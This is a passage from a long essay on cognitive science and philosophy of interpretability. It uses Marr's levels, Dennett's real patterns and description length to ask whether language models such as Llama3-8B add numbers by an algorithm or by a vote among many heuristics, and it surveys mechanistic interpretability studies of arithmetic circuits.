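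Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) showed in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* that a single tree can replace the whole forest and give the same prediction for every possible input. They wrote a program that finds the smallest such tree, measured by number of leaves or by depth (the largest number of questions on any path). This problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, but theirs succeeded on six real datasets, including breast cancer diagnoses and credit applications. Each forest had ten trees with at most three questions on any path.

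On average, the forests had 51 leaves in total, while the equivalent single tree had 227 when the program minimised leaves and 567 when it minimised depth. For three of the datasets, the single tree with the fewest leaves had fewer than the forest, but for breast cancer it had 890 and the forest had 61. Size therefore doesn't consistently favour either description, although there may be a more general case that shorter descriptions are the right ones.

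Many of the single tree's branches only reproduce the forest's output on inputs that never occur. Vidal and colleagues give the example of a patient who is both male and pregnant. When they pruned the branches that contained no training data, the average size fell to 33 leaves, while accuracy on new data only fell from 0.804 to 0.803. The pruned tree may disagree with the forest on some inputs, but it might be the most useful thing to show an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

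If "what the system does" means which function it computes, the forest and the unpruned tree describe it equally well, but they are different procedures. Evaluating the forest can take up to 30 questions, three per tree, whereas the shallowest equivalent tree takes about nine on its longest path. Deleting one tree from the forest changes the prediction only where the vote was close enough for that tree to matter, and the single tree has no corresponding part to delete. A computer that runs the forest is therefore running the vote, and the single tree is a different algorithm, in Marr's sense, for the same function. The single tree's questions also come in sequence, whereas the vote has no order, so we can't tell from the function alone whether the procedure that computes it is ordered.

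The same reasoning applies to a language model. Even if a neat sequence of steps reproduced all of Llama3-8B's answers, including the mistakes, the network might not take those steps. The ablation experiments are evidence that it uses a vote among heuristics, because removing particular heuristics made it worse at the sums that depended on them.

### Whether people add up cues

Anyone can find out which procedure a forest runs by reading its program. Psychologists who study human judgement have no such program to read, and they have argued for decades about what they can infer about the mind when a sum of cues predicts people's judgements. The simplest such sum is tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, ignores differences in their importance and chooses the option with the most.

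Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence that equal weights work surprisingly well. At the University of Oregon, he predicted how the faculty would later rate psychology graduate students from their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. He put the three measures on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The totals correlated at 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements, although the committee's figure was based on only 23 of the 111 students. Weights fitted by regression gave a correlation of 0.38 on students outside the sample used to fit them.

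Dawes thought that people are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients would survive, but a weighted sum of the recorded features did. The sum succeeded because the doctors had already done the difficult work of deciding what to look for, so here, too, much of the work came before the vote.

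A model that outperforms a doctor does not describe how that doctor thinks. Psychologists also fitted weighted sums to people's judgements themselves, often with great success, and these models were easier to mistake for descriptions of the process. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) used the more cautious term "paramorphic" for such models. As Dawes explains the term, a paramorphic model simulates a judge's decisions with a weighted sum that the judge need not compute. Hoffman used the phrase "mental process" to mean only a functional relationship between information and judgement, which is closer to Marr's computational level than to his algorithmic one.

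Hoffman shows that regression weights can be misleading. If a judge's ratings correlate 0.4 with one cue and 0 with another, and the cues correlate 0.707 with each other, regression assigns the cues weights of 0.8 and −0.566, even if the judge never saw the second cue. Hoffman proposed a corrected measure of relative weight, which in this case gives all the weight to the first cue.

Dawes also reports an experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson assigned a value to each of a set of ellipses based on its size ($i$), eccentricity ($j$) and greyness ($k$). Their formula was $ij+jk+ik$, so the effect of each property depended on the other two. An equally weighted sum of the three properties nevertheless had a correlation of 0.97 with the values. A sum can therefore match the output of a process almost perfectly even if no property contributes separately to that output.

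Tallying can still be a process model if it is used to predict more than the output. Someone who actually tallies should look at every available cue, take longer when there are more cues, and have no preference about which cue comes first. Experimenters can test this by recording which information people look up. Benjamin Kleinmuntz had clinicians think aloud as they made diagnoses, and the program he wrote to simulate them was a branching sequence of questions, more like a decision tree than a tally.

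There is better evidence for the vote in Llama3-8B than for the vote in a doctor's head, because the network's MLPs actually add their neurons' contributions and researchers can remove those contributions one at a time. Hoffman's problem is more of a concern for the labels on the neurons. A neuron could match a rule because it responds to something else that usually accompanies the rule's pattern. To tell which one the neuron responds to, researchers would need prompts that contain the pattern without the thing that usually accompanies it.

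## Marr's Type 2 theories and the "bag of tricks" view of vision

Before he wrote *Vision*, Marr warned in a 1977 paper that some problems may never have the clean computational theory he wanted, because the brain solves them with a collection of many small processes that has no simpler description. He was thinking of biology and of the computer programs of his day, but such a collection is close to a bag of heuristics.

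### Two types of theory

Marr says that a problem has a Type 1 theory when we can state what a system has to compute, and why, separately from any algorithm for computing it. The Fourier transform has a Type 1 theory because mathematicians can define it without choosing a method for computing it. A faster method appeared in 1976, but it added nothing to our understanding of what a Fourier transform is. Marr compares a Type 1 theory to a result in mathematics because, once found, it doesn't have to be found again.

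Marr thinks that stating a goal doesn't adequately describe a problem. "Take the opponent's king", for example, gives the goal of chess but hardly describes the problem of playing it. He offers no rule for deciding when a description is adequate, and compares the decision to judging whether a mathematical result counts as a substantial new theorem. *Vision* doesn't provide a rule either. *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* points out that he never gave a systematic account of what the computational level must contain, and that his remarks about it are often brief and vague.

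A problem has a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting simultaneously and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Any summary of the processes would then leave out something that matters. Marr doesn't say how to measure simplicity, but later work on compression offers ways to do so.

Marr adds in a footnote that the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 theories is a spectrum. We can often study physical influences separately. Under normal conditions, for example, we can calculate the electrical forces on an object without considering gravity. But some processes involve several influences of about equal importance at once, and many cases fall in between.

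### Marr's examples

Marr's first example is protein folding, in which a long chain of amino acids bends into a particular shape that researchers want to predict. Many influences act on the chain, and although only a few matter at any moment, those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some influences, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage of the folding. In 1977, Marr thought the most promising studies took a brute-force approach. Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel modelled the amino acids in some detail, along with the effects of the surrounding fluid and random heat, and ran the simulation until the shape settled.

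A bag of heuristics resembles a folding protein in that many things act at once. But in a bag, the list of heuristics is long, while the rule for combining them is very short. In a protein, the effect of one influence depends on the shape that the others have already produced, so no influence has a fixed effect like a heuristic's vote. Llama3-8B lies somewhere between the two, because its late neurons depend on earlier ones but the final votes are simply added together.

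Another of Marr's examples is closer to a bag of tricks. To see an object, the visual system has to separate it from its background, and Marr suspects that this "figure-ground problem" is a mixture of several smaller problems. Solving it requires many facts about images, which ultimately derive from the way matter holds together. Researchers have to work out the techniques one by one, and each addition improves the performance of the whole and allows it to handle more complicated images. The toy bag for adding two digits is similar, because removing its heuristic for odd results doesn't affect the even ones.

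The texture example contrasts a messy theory with a neat one. Julesz proposed that people can distinguish two textures only if the textures differ in their first-order or second-order statistics. First-order statistics measure how often each brightness occurs. Second-order statistics measure how often each pair of brightnesses occurs at two points a given distance and direction apart. Marr calls this a clean Type 1 theory.

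Marr's own theory of texture was Type 2. He proposed that early vision produces a "primal sketch", a description of the intensity changes and local geometry in an image. Many grouping processes then organise the elements of the sketch, some with seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical or horizontal arrangements, and simple comparisons of the results reveal differences in texture. Julesz had found patterns with different second-order statistics that people can't tell apart. These show that his rule is incomplete, but they don't contradict it, since it states only what is necessary for seeing a difference. Marr saw his work as an attempt to specify which second-order differences people can see.

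Marr also suggested in 1977 that English syntax might have only a Type 2 theory. Speakers have to turn nonsequential thoughts into a sequence of words, and listeners have to reverse the process. The rules of grammar might be wired-in conventions for this tedious job rather than deep principles about intelligence. He was more optimistic by the time of *Vision*. In its closing dialogue with an imaginary questioner, *In Defense of the Approach*, he calls syntax "almost a module". He says that it has to interact with meaning in only a small number of ways, and that Mitchell Marcus had shown that a largely separate parser could be very successful. A problem that looks like Type 2 can therefore turn out to be closer to Type 1.

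The questioner also asks what Marr's approach would probably fail at. Marr answers, "Systems that are not modular", and again gives protein folding as his example. The questioner, not Marr, then suggests that a process may have "no clean theory" if it doesn't run smoothly without conscious attention.

### Two ways to choose the wrong theory

Marr thought that someone who solves a problem with a large and clumsy set of processes may have missed a Type 1 theory, because the decisions that matter can disappear beneath the "mound of small administrative decisions" needed to get any program working. Failing to find a Type 1 theory therefore doesn't show that none exists. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues matched thousands of neurons in Llama3-8B to simple rules, but a compact theory might still explain why the model has those rules and not others.

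The opposite mistake is to accept a neat theory that only approximates what happens. Marr warns that even if Julesz's theory usually predicts which textures people can distinguish, the true explanation may be quite different in nature. An abstract theory of syntax might likewise be an illusion, and the processes it approximates might be "all the theory that there is". The theory that Llama3-8B adds is neat and correctly predicts nearly all of the model's answers to addition problems, but someone who inferred that the model carries digits would probably be wrong.

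Marr's complaint about heuristic programs in *The Philosophy and the Approach* concerns the first kind of mistake. When people in artificial intelligence treated a program as a theory of its task, they began to explain each ability by a special mechanism. They also treated data structures, such as lists of an object's properties, as theories of how to represent knowledge. They often had to run a program to find out whether it would handle a particular case. Similarly, the labels on Llama3-8B's neurons indicate which heuristics should apply to 226 − 68, but finding out whether the model will get it right requires adding up the actual votes or running the model.

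Marr saw some value in Type 2 theories but judged them harshly. A Type 2 theory's only virtue might be that it works, so in his view "it is interesting only if it does". Most of the well-known early programs failed this test or were too simple to be interesting as Type 1 theories. He thought David Waltz's program for interpreting line drawings of blocks was perhaps the only really successful Type 2 theory from this period. Waltz catalogued the physically possible ways for up to four edges to meet, including the edges of shadows. His program then looked for an interpretation in which all the junctions were consistent. For example, an edge that was convex at one end had to be convex at the other. Each check was local, but together they often left only one interpretation of the whole drawing.

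### Ramachandran's tricks

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran proposed that vision is a "bag of tricks". He argued that evolution has given us many shortcuts that work well enough in ordinary conditions, and that researchers should try to discover these shortcuts instead of assuming that an elegant theory lies behind them. Marr had allowed for part of this, since he expected evolution to add new visual modules as animals faced new conditions and saw no reason why a single theory should cover them all. Ramachandran considered such a mixed collection the normal case.

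Some of the evidence comes from apparent motion, in which a dot disappears, another appears nearby, and people see a single dot move. The visual system has to decide which dot in the first image matches which dot in the second. Shimon Ullman wrote an algorithm that finds the set of matches with the smallest total distance, using only local information. Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski, in *A Critique of Pure Vision* (1994), accept that the algorithm works on a computer but argue that human vision takes more into account.

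In one display, two dots at opposite corners of a square alternate with two at the other corners. People see the dots move either horizontally or vertically, with equal probability. When several of these squares flash together, people always see all the dots move in the same direction. If the direction seen in each square were independent of the others, six squares would all match only about 3 per cent of the time.

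Another display has three dots in a column on the left and a shaded square on the right. The three dots vanish, and two dots appear on the right, one above the square and one below it. People see all three dots move, with the middle one passing behind the square. If the middle dot is the only one in the display, people just see it blink on and off. But if they hear a tone in the left ear when it comes on and in the right ear when it goes off, they see it move behind the square. (The experiment with tones was unpublished when Churchland and colleagues described it.)

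These results count against Ullman's algorithm as an account of human vision, but they don't show that vision lacks a computational theory. Neighbouring things often move together, and objects still exist when hidden. These are facts about the physical world, like the facts about surfaces on which Marr and Poggio based their stereo algorithm. The summary of *The Perception of Apparent Motion*, which Ramachandran wrote with Stuart Anstis in 1986, even describes the tricks as reflecting "a built-in knowledge of properties of the physical world". If such facts explain why a trick works, the trick has a small Type 1 theory of its own.

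Marr's favourite example of a simple visual system, the housefly's, supports this reply. Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio found that about five separate, inflexible visual systems control the fly's flight. One makes the fly land when its view expands quickly, as it does when a surface is close. Another steers it towards small moving targets, using only the target's direction and how fast that direction is changing. Its settings suit another fly a few inches away, so the fly will miss a larger, more distant target, such as an elephant 100 yards away. The fly probably has no conception of a surface. This is a clear example of a bag of tricks, but Marr listed Reichardt and Poggio's analysis among his Type 1 theories because each system performs a task that they could state and explain.

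The effect of the tones is more awkward for Marr. He could accept any number of tricks, but he also said that the visual system should be roughly modular so that new facilities could be added easily. If sounds change what people see, vision is less separate from hearing than a modular design would suggest. He could reply, as he did about syntax, that vision is almost a module because there are only a few kinds of interaction. That reply would be weaker if researchers found many more kinds.

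Other defenders of clean theories say the tricks are more closely related than they look. Edge's *Selection and Perception* argues that a few "deep and elegant principles" explain many apparently separate effects, sometimes with mathematical precision. One is the principle of generic views, which says that the visual system prefers interpretations that don't depend on an unusual viewpoint. For example, a straight line in a painting could depict a circle seen exactly edge-on, but people see it as a straight line in three dimensions, because a circle would look straight only from very unusual viewpoints. A researcher who had studied each effect separately might have recorded a dozen tricks that this one principle explains.

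Researchers may also lack a clean theory of vision because they have misidentified its task, which would make sensible processes look like arbitrary tricks. Marr thought the purpose of vision was to produce a useful description of the world, above all of the shapes in it. Churchland and colleagues think vision evolved to improve the control of movement and that people represent in detail only what is relevant at the moment. Shimon Edelman argues against equating the purpose of vision with recovering the three-dimensional structure of objects, because where one object ends and another begins is partly a matter of interpretation.

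By 2023, lecture slides for a University of Illinois computer vision course stated that none of the particulars of Marr's approach had worked out for either human or computer vision. But as Marr said, the failure of a particular clean theory doesn't show that no clean theory is possible.

### What a Type 2 system lacks

Marr does not say whether a Type 2 system has an algorithmic level. On one interpretation, it does and lacks only a separate computational theory. The processes that distinguish textures work on representations and follow procedures, even though nobody can derive those procedures from a clean statement of the task. The best evidence for this interpretation is that Marr called Waltz's program a Type 2 theory in 1977 and wrote in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that Waltz's catalogue led to "an effective and efficient algorithm". This evidence isn't conclusive, because the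 two remarks come from different works. Waltz's rules also reflect which arrangements of blocks are physically possible, which brings his program closer to Type 1.

The alternative interpretation is that without a computational theory, there is no computation for an algorithm to implement. Marr also gives this interpretation some support. In 1977 he introduces algorithms as ways of implementing a computation, and in the summary of the levels in *Vision* he defines the middle level by the question of how "this computational theory" can be implemented. If there is no such theory, the question doesn't apply. We could still describe the processes, but we could not separate the task from the method of doing it.

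This second interpretation is too strict, because a problem can have a clear input and output without having a Type 1 theory. Predicting how a protein folds means starting with a sequence of amino acids and producing a shape. Levitt and Warshel's simulation was a method for doing this, even if no simple theory explains why a given sequence produces a given shape. So a Type 2 problem can specify what to compute, which an algorithm needs, without a compact account of how the answer depends on the input. Such an account would help us understand why the algorithm works.

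(Marr's example is slightly confusing because he sometimes refers to the problem of predicting the fold and sometimes to the folding itself. The simulation follows an algorithm, but it doesn't follow that the protein does.)

### Arithmetic already has a clean theory

Addition clearly has a Type 1 theory, which Marr set out in his discussion of the cash register. So even if an algorithm must implement a computational theory, there is one for a collection of heuristics that adds to implement. Marr's distinction between the two types also applies to problems, and a system can solve a Type 1 problem with a messy set of processes.

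The questioner in *In Defense of the Approach* imagines that networks of neurons cannot easily implement an excellent theory of some process but are well suited to a "poor man's version" of it. Marr agrees that this can happen and thinks it already has, with Berthold Horn's equations for recovering an object's shape from its shading. The equations are probably unreasonably hard for neurons to solve, and human judgements of shape from shading, which are very limited, may rest on simplistic assumptions that are often false. Marr still thinks that Horn's work was probably indispensable for discovering the version people use.

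The theory of addition has served the same purpose in research on Llama3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues needed it to predict which neurons a particular sum would depend on and to identify which of the model's answers were mistakes.

Someone who favours the stricter interpretation could respond that the theory of addition belongs to the researchers and not to the model. Marr similarly thinks that people who do sums in their heads are good at something, "but it is not arithmetic", and that nobody is close to understanding what it is. Perhaps Llama3-8B is also good at something else, such as predicting text, and its sums are a by-product. The relevant computational theory would then be a theory of prediction, which might explain both the successes and the mistakes. This would change our account of what the algorithm is for, but the model would still have the votes and the procedure for combining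 them.

The toy bag shows that a system can be a bag of heuristics without being Type 2. A little number theory explains why its nine heuristics always give the right sum. Nobody has produced a comparable explanation for the heuristics in Llama3-8B, which overlap and sometimes fail. Marr suggested that even when no such explanation exists, the details of a set of processes can be informative, because at some point the limits of the machine begin to affect how the processes work. One limit in Llama3-8B may be the form in which it receives numbers. A model that receives 158 as a single token has to extract the digits before it can carry anything, and this may have made broad rules about ranges and remainders easier to learn than the school method of adding digit by digit.

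## Compression and real patterns as tests of an algorithmic description

Marr thought that some sets of processes might be their own simplest description, but he gave no measure of simplicity. One natural measure is length. By that measure, a description is algorithmic when it states what the system does more briefly than a list of the system's parts or a list of its inputs and outputs. The carrying rule passes because a page of instructions replaces an endless table of inputs and outputs. A lookup table fails because it is itself the list of inputs and outputs. Whether a bag of heuristics passes depends on how much its heuristics have in common.

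### Dennett's noisy bars

This idea has a well-known philosophical source in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), which examines whether beliefs really exist and begins with an easier case. Dennett printed six rectangular frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, making five black bars, and then added random errors at various rates. The bars are almost perfect in one frame, but the noise makes them invisible in another.

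Someone can always send a frame to a friend by stating the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. For the cleanest frames, "ten black, then ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions is shorter. Dennett took from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin the idea that a series is random if nothing shorter than the full list will reproduce it. Dennett concluded that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

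People can easily miss a real pattern. If we cut a noisy frame into groups of four dots and write each group as a single symbol, we can no longer see the bars, because groups of four don't line up with runs of ten. The neurons in Llama3-8B that Nikankin and colleagues couldn't classify could also have a pattern that was missed.

### Counting the bits

Description length makes the trade-off between pattern and exceptions exact:

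$$L = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given model})$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the pattern, and the second is the number needed to correct its errors. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about 9.8 bits. If one dot in a hundred has the wrong colour, listing the nine exceptions takes about 88 bits, so describing the frame as bars saves a great deal. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, as in two of Dennett's frames, listing the 225 exceptions one by one takes about 2,200 bits, far more than the full list. A code that exploits the known error rate needs about 730, so the bars still save something. When half the dots are wrong, no code saves anything on average.

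More than one description can be shorter than the full list. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for many errors. Brown has found order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of the patterns is real.

Llama3-8B's additions present the same choice. There are 90,601 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, and writing out the model's answers to all of them takes about 840,000 bits. Jones would say "it adds, with these exceptions". The model gets about 3 per cent of the additions wrong, and identifying each prompt and its wrong answer takes roughly 26 bits, so the exceptions take about 70,000 bits. Brown would describe the bag of heuristics. Labelling a neuron with something like "results from 150 to 180" takes about 21 bits,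 and 8 more could record the strength of its vote. For the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues examined, that comes to about 93,000 bits before any corrections.

These estimates are rough, but they show a problem with the proposal. Jones's description, "it adds", is probably the shorter summary of the answers alone, and it belongs to the computational level. If the only data are inputs and outputs, a search for a short description can find the function without finding the algorithm that computes it.

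### What the description has to fit

Regular behaviour doesn't guarantee an orderly process behind it. According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor would expect the system to contain a purer form of the pattern with noise laid over it, as in the program that printed the bars. Dennett replies that many small processes can together approximate an ideal order that none of them follows. Selection can push them towards that order, as evolution fitted birds' wings to aerodynamic principles that no bird represents. Training may have done the same to Llama3-8B's heuristics, in which case "it adds" would describe a real pattern in the model's answers but not in its procedure.

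To identify an algorithm, a description must also fit what happens inside the system. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, builds this requirement into his test by treating a computational interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps the physical system's states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. Whatever would happen in the machine under different circumstances must correspond to what would happen in the system. Among rival interpretations, Millhouse favours the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

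Millhouse measures the length of the interpretation, which blocks claims such as that a brick wall runs a chess program. To support that claim, someone would have to list which arrangement of the wall's molecules stands for which position on the board, and the list would contain the whole game. *Really Real Patterns* (2022), also by Millhouse, extends the idea to patterns in general, so that a system instantiates a pattern well when a short program can compute the interpretation. For a heuristic in Llama3-8B, the program can be very short, since it reads one neuron and checks whether its activation is high. Someone who claimed that the model carries digits would have to say which activations stand for the carried 1.

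James Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), add two requirements for real patterns. A pattern must support predictions about unobserved cases, and it must be indispensable, meaning that no other real pattern yields the same information with less computation. They measure computation by logical depth, which is roughly the time it takes to compute the data from a very short description.

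Dennett's discussion of the Game of Life shows why the time a description takes to use matters as well as its length. Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One short law and a starting position determine everything that follows, so together they are already a complete description. But observers also notice "gliders", small groups of cells that travel diagonally, and "eaters" that can destroy a glider in four steps. Dennett imagines a grid of about ten trillion cells that plays chess. Anyone who recognised the game could guess the next move without calculating every cell. Similarly, Llama3-8B's weights already determine its answers, so a description of its heuristics is worth adding only if it is shorter or takes less effort to use.

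Abel Suñé and Manolo Martínez argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't secure the indispensability they want. They base their own criterion on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data given other information. This suggests testing whether knowing Llama3-8B's heuristics shortens the description of anything else once we already know that the model adds. It does for the ablation experiments, because the heuristics indicate which sums an ablation will disrupt. It should for the model's mistakes too, but the evidence for that is thinner.

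### A million sums from 29 heuristics

An invented example shows how much a bag of heuristics can compress. To add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999, a lookup table needs 1,000,000 entries. A bag needs only 29 heuristics, one for each possible remainder when the sum is divided by 5, by 7, by 8 and by 9. Each heuristic fires when the sum has its remainder and gives one vote to every number from 0 to 1,998 with that remainder.

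For 347 + 586, four heuristics fire:

| Divisor | Remainder of 347 | Remainder of 586 | Remainder of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Only 933 gets four votes. 1,437, for example, gets three, because it has the right remainders for 7, 8 and 9 but leaves 2 when divided by 5. The method always works because no two of the 1,999 possible results have the same four remainders. No two of the divisors share a factor, so by the Chinese Remainder Theorem, numbers with the same four remainders must differ by a multiple of 5 × 7 × 8 × 9 = 2,520, which is more than the gap between any two possible results.

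The figure of 29 makes the bag look more compact than it is, because it leaves out what the system needs to check the conditions. The system can work out the result's remainders from those of the two numbers. For example, if they leave 4 and 5 when divided by 7, the result must leave 2. Listing these combinations takes 25 + 49 + 64 + 81 = 219 entries, one for each pair of remainders. Listing the remainders of the numbers themselves takes another 4,000, four for each number from 0 to 999, and listing the votes takes 7,996. The total is 12,215 entries, about 1 per cent of the lookup table. The description shrinks to a few lines in any programming language that has a remainder operation.

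This bag of heuristics is an algorithm called residue arithmetic. Engineers have built hardware around it because the remainders can be added separately, with no carrying from one to the next. So a textbook algorithm can take the form of unrelated-looking detectors whose outputs are added in no particular order.

Now suppose someone keeps the 29 heuristics and the vote but scrambles the conditions that trigger each heuristic. There are 23,751 ways to choose four heuristics from 29, so each of the 1,999 results can have its own randomly chosen set of four that fires whenever that result is correct. The correct answer gets four votes and no other number gets more than three, so the scrambled bag is as accurate as the original. But stating which heuristics go with which result takes about 29,000 bits, and stating the conditions takes even more, because there is no shortcut from the two numbers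 to the right heuristics. One could list, for each heuristic, every pair of numbers that should trigger it, which would take four million entries in total, or add the numbers first, which would make the heuristics pointless.

The two bags have the same number of heuristics, combine them by the same rule and give the same answers, yet only the first passes the test. To tell whether a network's bag is an algorithm by this standard, we therefore need to know whether a shorter rule generates its heuristics, not how many it contains.

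### Small networks that add in circles

Researchers have found such rules in small networks trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $n$. On a clock, for example, $n = 12$ and 8 + 6 gives 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed one-layer transformers trained on this task and found wave-like patterns of three to eight frequencies in the weights and activations. For each frequency, the network placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this method to rotating points.

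Zhong, Liu and colleagues later found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that small changes to the training set-up could produce qualitatively different algorithms. The "Clock" adds the two numbers' angles, whereas the "Pizza" averages their positions on the circle. One network can contain both.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In their model of what these networks do, the score of a candidate answer $k$ to $a + b$ is

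$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}(k-a-b)\right)$$

where $f_1$ to $f_m$ are the frequencies the network has learned. This is a vote. Every frequency gives the correct answer 1, the highest possible value, and gives most other candidates less. With $n = 59$ and a single frequency of 1, the number next to the correct answer gets 0.99, so the two are hard to separate. A second frequency of 11 gives the neighbour only 0.39, and the totals become 2 and 1.38.

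McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the frequencies are random and we want a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer wins by more than 0.1 per frequency, their formula gives 6 frequencies for $n = 100$ and 9 for $n = 10{,}000$, while the lookup table becomes 10,000 times as long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that shared wave-like features can represent the whole addition table without a separate entry for each sum.

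There is good evidence that real networks follow the formula. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. With $n = 66$, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide 66 exactly, where a neuron can respond to one exact set of remainders. In that case, the construction in their paper is almost the residue bag. Each neuron fires only if the answer has a certain remainder, and the network chooses the answer with the highest total. One-layer networks without trainable representations of the numbers compressed the task less well, learning about $n/2$ frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer reduces the count.

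### Circles in language models

Those networks learned only modular addition, so they might be a poor guide to a language model that learned arithmetic from text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied Llama3.1-8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues also studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia 77.2 per cent.

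"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies represent a number as a generalised helix, which combines the number's position along a line with its positions on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits.

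To test the helix as a description of how GPT-J represents numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with one number changed, then restored the original number's activations and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. The true activations raised it by 8.34. A helix with nine coordinates raised it by 7.21, about 86 per cent as much, which is a large share for so short a description. A standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix did worse than the statistical summary when the task was to multiply a number by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers.

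The description in this work overlaps with the bag of heuristics, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists the work as evidence for algorithms and presents the bag of heuristics as an opposing view. A neuron that fires when the result leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 is a modulo heuristic, but it also detects a position on the circle with period 5. Range heuristics could likewise correspond to stretches of the line or of the largest circle, in which case the circles would summarize some of the heuristics.

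Other studies break the computation down differently. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and their combined output was 95. The toy bag for two digits also combines size with the last digit. Baeumel and colleagues report that the groups of neurons they found for units, tens and hundreds work in parallel and independently. They conclude that models use structured processes and not merely heuristics, but parallel, independent groups are also compatible with an unordered bag.

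*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a bag of heuristics with a short summary. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, that fall into separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a cluster, the neurons' contributions add up to a position on a circle that encodes the remainder when the sum is divided by the cluster's period. Ablating the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while ablating all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

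Two of the 28 handle parity, one for odd sums and one for even. Ablating only these two shifted probability towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, much as deleting a parity heuristic from the toy bag creates ties. The largest circle alone could in theory distinguish all the numbers up to 100, but neighbouring numbers lie close together on it, and the smaller circles help to separate them. Much of the team works at Goodfire, whose post on the same research, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, describes the scheme as a variant of a residue number system in which the divisors may share factors.

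All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which a list of 28 neurons would not make obvious. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from the question "what month is six months after August?" into ordinary addition prompts. August is the eighth month, and the model became more likely to answer 14, but also more likely to answer 114. Residue arithmetic with these periods would produce that confusion. The researchers suggest that such small sums did not require the model to represent the hundreds.

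One reason for caution is that the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers by moving it around them. They also probably missed some neurons with longer periods, since the 28 neurons alone did worst when both numbers were large. Those 28 neurons, all in one layer, are few next to the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues examined in a closely related model, so the rest of the bag may have no comparable summary.

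We also can't assume that other models use circles to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch on addition. When the answer took up several tokens, each token required a sum modulo 1,000, which forced the models to develop circular representations. When the answer fitted into one token, several strategies were possible, and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights in training) affected which representation appeared.

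### Proofs as a measure of understanding

The length of a proof can also measure how much an explanation compresses. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks had an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. They attended far more to larger numbers and copied whichever number got the most attention.

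A proof, in this study, is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, so it gives the exact accuracy but, like a lookup table, uses no knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues then treated the network as three separate paths and checked each one, which cut the computation by a factor of about four million and still guaranteed 95 per cent accuracy. Proofs that relied fully on the attend-and-copy explanation were about 16 times shorter again, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70 per cent. Across 102 strategies, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and suggestive evidence indicated that proofs based on more faithful explanations lost less of their guaranteed accuracy as they got shorter.

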